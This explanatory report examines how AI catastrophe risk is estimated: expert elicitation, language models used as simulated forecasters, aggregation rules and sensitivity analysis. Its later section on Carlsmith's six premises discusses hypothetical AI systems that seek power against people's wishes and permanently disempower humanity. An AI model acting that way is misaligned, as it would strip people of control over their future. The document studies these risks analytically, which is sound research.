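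The other design addresses AI companies' rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticizes these rules for using vague terms such as "meaningful" help and for treating danger as yes-or-no. Companies also tend to compare a new model with earlier AI models instead of with a world without AI, so a series of small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any single release breaking the rule.

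Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network that would give the probability of crossing a defined threshold and update it as evidence comes in. In a small invented network, there is a 30% chance that an AI system can write scam messages as persuasive as an expert's. If it can, the chance that losses from scams will exceed some limit is 40%, and if it can't, the chance is 5%. The overall chance is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5%, or 15.5%. The system then passes a persuasion test that 90% of expert-level systems would pass, but only 20% of others. The chance that it can write at expert level rises to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or 66%, and the chance of exceeding the limit rises to about 28%, so a company that had promised to stop at 25% would have to stop.

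SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but the team simplified them to calculate only the overall probability that an attack succeeds. A fuller network can be used to calculate other probabilities, such as the chance of success at one step given success at another, and can include defensive measures as separate variables.

A causal model built as a Bayesian network needs many inputs. A yes-or-no variable that depends on four other yes-or-no variables needs 16 probabilities, one for each combination of their values, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to estimate many of these from little data. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

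In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on which structure suits which risk, and they warn that results from different structures are hard to compare. But they treat the broad assessment as a base on which the other two designs can build. An analyst could use the broad assessment to search for scenarios, analyze the most serious ones with SaferAI's formula, and use a network to update the results as new tests come in.

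### Scenarios that nobody listed

The nine models are biased toward attacks that have happened before. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and think it may be justified over 12 months, because new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total in that time. Their example of an attack the models might miss is an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. The team also measured harm only in dollars of economic damage, although an attack on infrastructure can kill people.

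Even a new combination of familiar parts is hard to estimate. If no amateur has ever attacked a nuclear fuel plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase due to AI still gives zero. Someone would have to choose a number of attackers without historical data.

No scenario has negative harm, so including an omitted scenario can't lower the total. The sum over the listed scenarios is therefore a lower bound on the whole risk, provided that the listed estimates are not too high and no loss is counted twice. SaferAI's estimates may be too high, because the team left safeguards and defenders' responses out of its models.

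A lower bound is more useful for some decisions than for others. If the risk from the listed scenarios alone exceeds a regulator's limit, the regulator can act without waiting for a complete list. If it is below the limit, the regulator can't conclude that the system is safe enough. A company that wants to release a model needs an upper bound, which a list of scenarios can't provide on its own.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to lengthen the list. They divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those someone has imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Analysts who look only at the first group fall into what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

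Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe and send it to insurance underwriters, who would estimate its probability and cost. The underwriters would also revise their estimates as real events occur. The agency would combine the figures, publish them with the story, and then write the next one. The proposal aims to keep the storytellers independent of the underwriters. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to curb exaggerated fears, because a vague threat may look much less likely once someone has to explain how it would happen.

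Suppose the kinds of AI accident seen so far cost $1 billion once every ten years, or $100 million a year on average. Suppose also that underwriters judge that a catastrophe of a kind not yet seen would cost $200 billion and has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year, which adds an average of $400 million a year. An analyst who used only the record of past accidents would miss four-fifths of the $500 million total.

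The precedent is an American terrorism insurance program that has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, specified down to the street corner, hour and wind direction. But the exercise is mainly about losses, so it is little evidence that underwriters can judge the probability of something unprecedented. Such detail also makes probabilities harder to estimate usefully, because a bomb at exactly that corner and hour has almost no chance of happening. The useful estimate is the probability of any attack of roughly that kind. Someone has to decide which attacks are similar enough to include, and that decision is another structural assumption to publish.

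A list of ways AI could cause harm, however long, can't by itself justify high confidence that a risk is low. Wisakanto and colleagues say that no one can list them all, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process can't rule out unknown ones. Murray and colleagues are more hopeful and believe that ranges for every parameter, combined by simulation, allow high-confidence claims about the total risk. But a simulation varies only the parameters in the model, so even wide ranges don't account for a route to harm that the model omits.

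A missing route can easily matter more than everything on the list. Suppose the listed scenarios add up to a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, and a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the authors overlooked a route with a 5% yearly probability. That adds 0.5 percentage points, for a total of 0.6%. Better data on the listed scenarios would hardly help, because even halving their risk would only lower the total to 0.55%. To get the total below 0.2%, the authors would have to persuade the reader that the chance of such an oversight is under 2%.

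Authors could publish an estimate for everything their model leaves out, just as a leak term accounts for what is left out of the model of a single attack. Nobody could verify the estimate in advance, but outside experts could search for missing scenarios. If authors had put the chance of a serious omission at 2% and the search quickly found several, they would have to explain their estimate.

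## What should be published about the experts who supply the inputs?

Crime statistics can't show how much damage attackers would do with AI systems that don't exist yet, so modelers who need that figure have to ask people to estimate it. Murray and colleagues turned to experts for SaferAI's cyberattack models because so little data links actual harm to AI, and they note that the nuclear industry commonly does the same.

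Biosecurity researchers face the same shortage. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That fivefold increase comes from the specialists' judgment rather than a dataset, so to check it, readers need to know who the specialists were, what they were asked and why they answered as they did.

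Jackson and colleagues attribute this reliance on experts partly to poor tests. Tests can show that an AI system has an ability, but they provide little evidence of how often people would use it or what the consequences would be. Experts estimate these instead, so the uncertainty now lies in their personal judgment.

### How a structured elicitation runs

SaferAI's study of ransomware attacks on small firms used the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and revise their answers after seeing the group's reasoning.

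The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. In the first round, each expert worked alone and gave four numbers for every quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. The team also asked for written reasons. The experts then discussed one another's answers in an online workshop run by superforecasters, and afterwards each gave a second and final set of estimates alone. The team fitted a probability distribution to each expert's numbers and combined the distributions by simulation.

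The confidence figure changes what the range means. An expert who is 60% sure there will be 20 to 50 attackers is much less certain than one who is 90% sure of the same range. In a 2018 guide to the procedure, Victoria Hemming and colleagues convert such answers to the same confidence level by stretching the ranges. With a best guess of 30, the 60% range of 20 to 50 becomes a 90% range of 15 to 60.

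SaferAI's model had ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to provide 50 sets of numbers per round, over weeks or months. To reduce the load, Murray and colleagues didn't ask about attack steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. A reader who knows this can work out that AI could have raised the success rate of any skipped step by at most 18%, from 85% to 100%.

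### Who took part, and who didn't

The nine participants were about a fifth of the experts approached. Murray and colleagues call them a convenience sample, meaning they were chosen because they were available, not because they were representative. If experts who think AI barely helps hackers were more likely to decline because they saw the exercise as a waste of time, the panel's estimates would be too high. The number of refusals can't show whether this happened, but publishing it alerts readers to the possibility. Authors could learn more by asking everyone who declines one short question about the risk.

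A risk estimate can change substantially depending on which experts a team recruits. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compares two panels of human experts from an earlier SaferAI study, which asked how likely attackers would be to develop working malware with AI systems of different abilities. The panels' average answers differed by 16.6 percentage points, with one panel consistently lower.

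Readers also need to know about the experts' interests. A company's employees have a reason to play down the danger of its products, which is a concern when Anthropic uses a survey of 16 of its own staff as evidence. People who sell security services may have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Readers need to know the interests of those who check an estimate, too. Mario Fritz is an author of both *Scalable Delphi*, which is broadly favorable to the use of AI-simulated experts, and the SaferAI study that used them. Anyone can discover this by comparing the two author lists, but published studies often omit panelists' names.

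### The exact questions

The wording of a question can greatly change an expert's answer. In one question sheet, SaferAI stated that 30% of victims pay the ransom and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. It then asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. This could mean $550,000, the average among victims who pay, or $165,000 (30% of $550,000), the average when victims who pay nothing are included.

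The human experts took it to mean the first. Lorenz and Fritz gave the sheet to two panels of five simulated experts, with each panel running on a different AI model. In each panel, four of the five started from about $165,000. When the researchers reworded the question, all ten started within 6% of $550,000.

The simulated experts had answered a different question, and the difference was more than threefold. Lorenz and Fritz could find the cause because they had the question sheet and each simulated expert's reasoning. Someone who saw only the original answers might have concluded that the simulated experts expected AI to make ransoms smaller.

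### Individual answers and reasons

A group average can hide odd answers. In the SaferAI study, one expert's estimate for one quantity was a third of the baseline. Another expert gave the same estimate for one quantity at all five levels of AI ability, although estimates usually rose with ability.

Suppose the baseline is 30 attackers, eight experts say 45 and the ninth says 10. The average is about 41, which looks unremarkable. Someone who sees the individual answers can ask whether the ninth expert overlooked the baseline, as Murray and colleagues suspect happened in their study, or thinks AI would deter attackers. Identical answers may also not be a mistake, since an expert may believe that hacking ability has no effect on that quantity. The experts' written reasons may show which explanation is right.

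The team also checked whether experts were less sure when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranges always widened as the distance grew, and a correlation near 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

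A low score doesn't prove that an expert is overconfident. Someone with better information than the rest of the group could rightly give a narrow range far from the average, and the whole group could be wrong. But the nine experts clearly expressed uncertainty differently, and a reader who sees only the pooled range can't tell whose confidence shaped it.

Authors should publish both rounds of answers, because discussion can make estimates worse. In one of the simulated panels, the only expert to read the ransom question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after learning that it was an outlier. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the nine human experts' answers also drew closer together in the second round, yet fewer than 1% of their written reasons mentioned the group's average or its feedback.

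Written reasons are often missing or short. The experts left 13% of the boxes for reasons blank, and the reasons they wrote averaged 234 characters, about two short sentences. Even full reasons may not explain an estimate. For the most capable AI system, one simulated panel's median estimate was 27 attackers and the other's was 175, from a baseline of 10. Both panels mentioned limits on the number of attackers, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so a summary of their reasons would have made them look as if they agreed.

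### Anonymity

Anonymity protects experts who disagree with their employers or with famous colleagues. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a news article about the 272-expert survey by MIT and the University of Queensland, notes that anonymous ratings limit the pressure to conform. But with anonymous answers, readers couldn't tell if, say, the three lowest all came from people who own shares in AI companies.

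One compromise is to publish the names separately from the answers. The paper on that survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists 188 authors, presumably including many of the panelists. Readers can look up where those people work without learning who gave which rating.

Authors can also publish each answer under a code, together with the expert's type of employer. In a panel of nine, this may not keep the experts anonymous. If only one member works for an AI company, for example, the employer type identifies that person. The authors could then let an independent reviewer see who gave which answer and report whether the answers differed by type of employer.

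Other fields have similar rules. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who developed a widely used way of weighting experts by their past accuracy, holds that competent reviewers should have access to all the data, including the experts' names and answers. Studies that use his method typically name the experts, publish their answers under numbers, and let only reviewers see which number belongs to which expert.

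The US guidelines on earthquake hazards at nuclear sites put more weight on oversight. A committee wrote them in the 1990s after two large studies reached very different estimates for the same power plants. The committee concluded that many of the main pitfalls were procedural, not technical. For the most demanding studies, the guidelines call for a panel of reviewers who follow the work as it happens. They also distinguish experts who argue for a particular theory from those whose job is to weigh all the theories.

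SaferAI's study had lighter oversight, with one expert reviewing each baseline model and one reviewing all the values produced by simulated experts. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who see a finished model may be drawn toward its numbers. But the team already had every expert's numbers from both rounds of the IDEA procedure, along with any reasons they wrote, so publishing them required no further work from the experts.

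### How the answers are combined

Suppose three experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Their mean is about 7% and their median is 1%. A third way to combine the estimates is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, which here are roughly 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.25. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives 0.0136, which is a probability of about 1.3%.

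If a company had promised not to release a system with a risk above 5%, the mean would stop the release and the other two rules would allow it. The rules also react differently when one expert changes an answer:

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer rises to 40% | Lowest answer falls to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | 13.7% | 7.0% |
| Median | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% |

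The mean suits a reader who thinks one of the experts is right but can't tell which. To that reader, a one-in-three chance that the risk is 20% is alarming whatever the other two experts believe. The geometric mean suits someone who sees the answers as rough readings of the same quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, but it gives a lot of influence to an expert who answers close to zero. The median limits the influence of any one extreme answer, which is harmful if only that expert has spotted the danger but useful if the answer is a mistake.

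The choice between median and mean affects real surveys too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a survey question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, and either could have been the headline figure.

Cooke's method adds another choice by giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. If the three experts had weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, in the order above, the weighted mean would be 2.3%. With the weights reversed, it would be 14.2%. Readers therefore need the test questions, the scores and the weights.

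When an estimate has several inputs, the order of the calculation also matters. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks with a 50% success rate and another expects 100 attacks with a 5% success rate. Both expect five successes. Averaging their inputs first gives 55 attacks with a 27.5% success rate, or about 15 successes, three times what either expert expects. SaferAI's simulation avoids this because each round uses a single expert's values. Every expert is equally likely to be selected, so the average result works like the mean in the table, and one very high set of estimates can dominate it. For the human panel, the average increase in harm was above the middle half of the simulated results.

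### Language models as experts

SaferAI used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate all five experts, each with a different background. In the scenario that human experts also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and at most 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

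The gap in quantities has a large effect because the model multiplies them. Halving the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack cuts the total to an eighth. The ransom question may explain part of the gap, since $165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000. But Lorenz and Fritz used different AI models from SaferAI, and the match could be a coincidence.

Five simulated experts also provide less variety than five people. When Lorenz and Fritz ran different personas on the same AI model, the first answers differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 4.8 points for the same persona on different models. After the personas received a summary of the group's views, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models barely changed. A panel that runs on one AI model is therefore more like one expert asked five times. Researchers who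 use such a panel should name the model, publish the prompts and, ideally, repeat the exercise with a model from another developer.

Critics can also call the method circular, because language models are trained on what people have written, including earlier risk estimates. Kauk put the extinction question to 241 models without web access. The median answer was 10%, and the range for the middle 90% of models was 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Citing them as confirmation of the expert surveys may therefore count the same opinions twice.

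The charge is weaker for narrow questions. Lorenz and Fritz asked AI models to predict how well various AI agents would do on three hacking tests, given the scores of other agents. The two most capable models' predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The models weren't simply reciting results, since errors on one of the tests were about three to four times as large when they were asked for the scores from memory alone. They were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

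### An automated dashboard

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), launched in September, uses language models to forecast catastrophes directly. Each week, four AI models search the web and submit probabilities with a short explanation and a list of their main sources. The institute chooses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family, and publishes the unweighted median of their forecasts.

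On September 10, 2026, the median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The institute's human experts had given lower figures (0.3%, 2% and 5%), whereas SaferAI's simulated experts were more cautious than its human ones. Readers therefore can't correct for the use of AI by always adjusting in the same direction.

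The Forecasting Research Institute publishes its definitions, the names and separate forecasts of the four models, and its rule for combining the forecasts, so readers can test the result. For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% with a median of 6%, which means their mean was about 5.3%. Choosing between the median and the mean therefore made little difference in that case.

The definitions also contain a value judgment. For its forecasts of smaller disasters, the institute counts economic damage as well as deaths, and treats $220 billion as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, or $2.2 million per death. Someone who thinks this is too low would set a higher financial threshold, which would make the event less likely.

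The four models at launch were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Both companies have a commercial interest in how dangerous AI appears, and how they train their models could affect the answers. The models can also find the human panel's 2% forecast through web searches and adjust their own forecasts toward it, which makes circularity harder to rule out. Their explanations and source lists may show whether that happened.

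The panel will also change as developers release more capable models. If the forecast for 2050 rose from 6% to 8% in a week when a new model joined, readers would need to know whether the rise came from that week's news or from the change in the panel. The institute could show this by running both the old and new panels that week and publishing both results.

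## How does a sensitivity analysis show which assumptions carry the result?

A sensitivity analysis can show which inputs to a risk estimate are worth arguing about, which readers can't learn from the estimate alone. However, the methods differ in what they change, and some can miss the assumption that matters most.

### A catastrophe in four steps

Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if four steps all succeed. Nobody knows how likely any step is. For each one, the evidence fits a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, and the modelers think the two values equally likely. The risk is the product of the four probabilities:

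R = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

If the steps are independent, knowing the value for one doesn't help the modelers predict the others. There are then 16 equally likely combinations, which give five levels of risk.

| Steps with a probability of 0.9 | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of this case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1 in 16 |
| One | 0.09% | 4 in 16 |
| Two | 0.81% | 6 in 16 |
| Three | 7.29% | 4 in 16 |
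| Four | 65.61% | 1 in 16 |

The mean risk is 6.25% and the median is 0.81%. About two-thirds of the mean comes from the one combination in which every step is likely.

Now suppose the four values rise and fall together because they have a common cause. For example, every step might be likely if an AI system is more capable than expected, and unlikely if it is less capable. The risk is then equally likely to be 0.01% or 65.61%, so the mean is 32.8%. A list of the inputs and their ranges would look the same in both cases, even though one mean is five times the other.

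The difference follows from the rule for the mean of a product:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how much two quantities move together and is zero if they are independent. For two independent steps, the mean of the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the two steps always move together, the covariance adds 0.16 and raises the mean to 0.41.

Estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded doesn't solve this problem. It makes multiplying the probabilities valid once they are known, but the modelers are unsure what they are. If a study found that the first probability was 0.9, the modelers would have to decide whether to raise their estimates of the other three.

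If the modelers think there is a one-in-four chance that a common cause makes the steps move together, the mean doubles to 12.9%. The median stays at 0.81%, so a report that gave only the median would show no change.

### Mean or median

The mean is the right figure for a decision that depends on the chance of the catastrophe. An insurer that sells 160,000 policies against independent events of this kind, 10,000 for each of the 16 combinations, should expect 10,000 claims, or 6.25% of the policies. If it set its prices by the median, it would plan for only 1,296 claims and probably go bankrupt.

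The median is useful for a different purpose, judging whether the true probability is more likely to be above or below some level. In the independent case, there is a 69% chance that the risk is 0.81% or less. Someone planning research would want to know this, because a study might show whether the world is in one of the many low-risk cases or in the single case at 65.61%.

The median can also mislead, because greater uncertainty about the steps can lower it and make the risk look smaller. If the modelers were certain that each step had a probability of 0.5, the mean and the median would both be 6.25%. If they instead thought each probability was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the mean would still be 6.25%, but the median would fall to 0.81%.

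The effect reverses if the model describes survival instead. If humanity survives only when four steps all succeed, the same values as before give a mean risk of catastrophe of 93.75% and a median of 99.19%. More uncertainty now seems to make the world more dangerous. When authors publish only a median, their result therefore depends partly on which outcome they chose to break into steps.

### Changing one input at a time

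The simplest method is to set every input to a baseline value, move one input from its lowest value to its highest, and record the difference:

Dᵢ = R(pᵢ high, others at baseline) − R(pᵢ low, others at baseline)

In the example, the answer depends heavily on the baseline.

| Value of the other three steps | Risk if this step is 0.1 | Risk if this step is 0.9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.08 points |
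| 0.5 | 1.25% | 11.25% | 10 points |
| 0.9 | 7.29% | 65.61% | 58.32 points |

Most authors would choose the middle row, because 0.5 is the average value of each step. Their chart would show four equal bars, none above 11.25%. A reader couldn't tell from it that the risk could be 65.61%, because the authors raised only one step at a time.

The method is still useful because it needs few calculations, is easy to follow, and reveals mistakes such as an input that has no effect when it should. It also fully shows how the inputs affect the result if a model only adds them together, but models of catastrophe usually multiply them.

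### Sobol indices

Variance-based indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, avoid the choice of a baseline by letting all the inputs vary. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The first-order index is the share of the result's variance that one input explains by itself:

Sᵢ = Var(E[R | pᵢ]) ÷ Var(R)

E[R | pᵢ] is the average risk once the value of one step is known. The average risk over all values of the other steps is 1.25% if the first step is 0.1 and 11.25% if it is 0.9. The variance of these two averages is 0.0025. The variance of the risk over all 16 combinations is about 0.0244, so the index for the first step is 0.0025 ÷ 0.0244, or about 10%.

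The separate effects of the four steps add up to 41% of the variance. The other 59% comes from interactions, meaning that the effect of one step depends on the values of the others. Pairs of steps account for 39%, groups of three for 17% and all four together for 3%.

A reader who saw only the first-order indices might conclude that no step matters much. The total index corrects this by including every interaction in which a step takes part:

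Tᵢ = E[Var(R | all the other inputs)] ÷ Var(R)

A step's total index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if researchers learned the values of the other three steps but not that one. In the example, it is 45% for each step. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts toward every step involved.

The results also depend on the scale. On a logarithmic scale the four steps add instead of multiplying, so each explains exactly 25% of the variance and there are no interactions. That scale suits someone who cares about the risk's order of magnitude, but estimates of expected deaths need the ordinary scale, on which the rare 65.61% case dominates. Authors should say which scale they used.

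Sobol indices have a clear meaning only if the inputs are independent. If the four steps always move together, knowing one reveals the other three, so each first-order index is 100%. Each total index is zero, because the other three steps already determine the remaining one. Modelers therefore have to decide whether the steps are linked before they interpret the indices.

Most models have too many combinations of inputs to list, so analysts estimate the indices from random draws. A common scheme takes N × (k + 2) runs for k inputs, or 6,000 runs for four inputs if N is 1,000. That takes moments on a spreadsheet model but can be impractical for a slow simulation with hundreds of parameters, such as the CovidSim epidemic model.

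### Borgonovo's delta

Because variance gives so much weight to extreme values, a single rare case can decide the Sobol indices. The statistician Emanuele Borgonovo proposed a measure that compares whole distributions:

δᵢ = ½ × E[ ∫ |f(r) − f(r | pᵢ)| dr ]

Here f(r) is the distribution of the risk before anyone learns the input, and f(r | pᵢ) is the distribution afterward. Delta is zero if learning the input wouldn't change the distribution, and it can't exceed 1.

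In the example, the five levels of risk have chances of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 in 16. If researchers learn that one step is 0.9, the chances become 0, 2, 6, 6 and 2 in 16. The differences, ignoring their signs, add up to 6/16, and half of that is 3/16. Learning that the step is 0.1 gives the same figure, so delta is about 0.19 for every step. Delta is the same on a logarithmic scale because it depends only on how probable each level of risk is.

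Murray and colleagues calculated delta for each of the four factors in the formulas of SaferAI's nine cyberattack models, at three levels of AI ability. No single factor explained the spread in total harm, and they concluded that all four contributed similarly to the uncertainty. If so, no single dataset, such as a better count of attackers, would be enough to determine how much harm to expect.

This finding about uncertainty is separate from their analysis of what makes harm grow, which compared each factor's average with and without AI. Suppose the experts put the number of attackers between 10 and 1,000 in both situations. AI would then add nothing to harm through that factor, but the factor would still be a large source of uncertainty. A company deciding which defense to strengthen needs to know what makes harm grow, while a research funder deciding what to measure needs to know where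 the uncertainty comes from.

The delta indices treat all the steps of an attack as one factor, so they don't show which step is the most uncertain. They also don't cover assumptions that the team kept fixed, such as the assumption that defenders don't respond.

### Changing the structure

Modelers have to build a second model to test a structural assumption. In the four-step example, a critic might argue that the last two steps are really one event under two names. Removing one of them doubles the mean from 6.25% to 12.5%. Learning that one step's probability is 0.9 would raise the mean slightly less, to 11.25%. Another critic might point to a separate route that has a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe when the four steps do not all occur, which would raise the mean to about 10.9%.

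Modelers can also treat the choice of structure as an uncertain input. If they give equal weight to the version with independent steps and the version in which the steps move together, the mean is 19.5%, and the choice between the two versions has a first-order index of 21%. Someone still has to choose the weights, possibly without any relevant data, so readers should see the result for each version as well as the average.

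Modelers often assume that variables are independent without justifying the assumption. Jackson and colleagues observe that simpler risk models often treat their variables as independent or only weakly related, including some models based on FAIR, a widely used framework for estimating losses from cyberattacks. Bayesian networks can represent links between variables, but only if the modelers think to include them.

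### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known step-by-step argument in the debate about AI and extinction is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021, when he worked at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. The report concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability of being true by 2070, assuming the earlier premises were true.

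The last column of the table applies the one-at-a-time method. Each row shows what the total would be if that row's premise were certain and the others kept his values.

| Premise | Carlsmith's value | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power against people's wishes but still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
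| Some of these systems seek power and do great damage, for example over $1 trillion | 65% | 7.9% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 12.8% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying his values gives about 5%. The total would rise most if either the third or the fifth premise were certain. If both were certain, it would be 32%, whereas adding their separate effects to the original 5% would give only about 21%.

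Carlsmith warned readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. He also called the total a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. He would have added perhaps one or two percentage points to account for that.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought this correction was far too small. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near one half. The combined probability for n steps then tends toward 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three.

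Soares added that people forget how much they would have learned by the time the later steps arrived. If the first few steps of a detailed prediction come true, they probably share a cause, and the remaining steps deserve much higher probabilities. His own probabilities for the six premises multiplied to about 69%, and those for a three-step version of the same argument gave 77%.

The two men also disagreed about a possible common cause, society's response to early accidents. Carlsmith doubted the fourth premise partly because he thought people would probably see smaller failures first and react to them. He also thought the world might respond effectively after a trillion-dollar disaster, which would make the fifth premise less likely. Soares replied that the coronavirus had been a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments would still not stop the riskiest virus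 research. Carlsmith pointed to the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Society's response to early accidents would therefore shift the probabilities of at least two premises in the same direction.

In his reply, Carlsmith accepted that such links exist and said he was considering a higher value for the fifth premise because of them. But he denied that long chains are always a mistake. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them needs several unlikely things to happen, and a forecast that skips the steps can hide this. He thought a good argument should make any common cause a separate premise. He also saw little connection between some of his premises, such as when advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe.

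Soares's objection is a reason to suspect bias, but we can't tell from it how large the bias is. His own answers fell by only eight points when the number of steps doubled. Carlsmith's three-step version also gave about 5%, but he had adjusted his probabilities to be consistent across versions, so the agreement is weak evidence. A more informative test would be to give the two versions to different groups of people and compare their totals.

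In a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, AI destroys humanity only if several layers of protection all fail. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that, for someone with no reason to favor any particular outcome, the links between the layers make the probability of destruction higher than it first appears.

Links between premises can also lower an estimate. Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of this claim, and the leading defenses of the claim do not establish that version. A reader persuaded by this criticism should probably lower the probabilities of Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises together. Halving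 all three would cut the total to an eighth of its value, about 0.6%.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%, in a note that doesn't give new values for the premises. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping his other four values gives 9.9%. Raising only the fifth, from 40% to 78%, gives 10%. The note doesn't indicate whether he had either change in mind. In November 2025, Carlsmith announced that he had left Open Philanthropy and would join Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. Soares remains much more pessimistic. In a 2025 book, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

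### Full distributions, and a model anyone can run

In 2022 a health economist who writes as Froolow used full distributions for the steps in Carlsmith's chain. He asked 42 readers of online forums about AI risk for their own probabilities, adapting the questions to cover an AI that escapes human control at any date. In each of 5,000 rounds, a spreadsheet picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together.

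The mean risk was about 9.6%. About half the rounds gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% of them gave a risk of 50% or more. Froolow's headline estimate was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. He argued that people had overestimated the danger because they ignored this lopsided spread.

Critics replied that the mean was the right basis for a bet or a funding decision, which would leave the estimate near 10%. The four-step example supports their view. Froolow answered that his main point was the distribution, not the choice of average. That point still holds, because a funder could prepare differently for a world that is probably safe but possibly very dangerous than for one where the risk is known to be 10%. But the distribution came from the opinions of forum readers, so it can't show that the world is probably safe.

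Picking each answer from a different person also removed any correlation between a person's answers to different steps. For example, someone who thinks AI will be hard to make safe may also think it will be hard to stop. When Froolow kept each person's answers together, the mean rose to 17.3% and the geometric mean of the odds to 2.3%. Missing survey answers may explain part of the difference. Even so, the same answers produced headline estimates ranging from 1.6% to 17.3%, depending on how he combined and averaged them.

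Froolow's follow-up work tested the structure of Carlsmith's model. Carlsmith's chain of steps doesn't account for the order of events, so Froolow built a model in which the outcome depends on whether an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to the safety problem or an unrelated disaster comes first. He fixed the probability of each step at its average and let only the dates vary, so that any change would come from the new structure. The risk from an out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, because in some runs the solution or another disaster came first.

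That result depends on further structural assumptions, as Froolow acknowledged. His model treats the solution as a single event that removes the risk completely, and it assumes that researchers lack time rather than money or skill. Other changes to the model could raise the estimated risk. For example, the chain considers only one dangerous AI system, although containing the first might not help with the next. Froolow's figures rest on what a small group believed in 2022, so they are now useful mainly for showing how much structure can matter.

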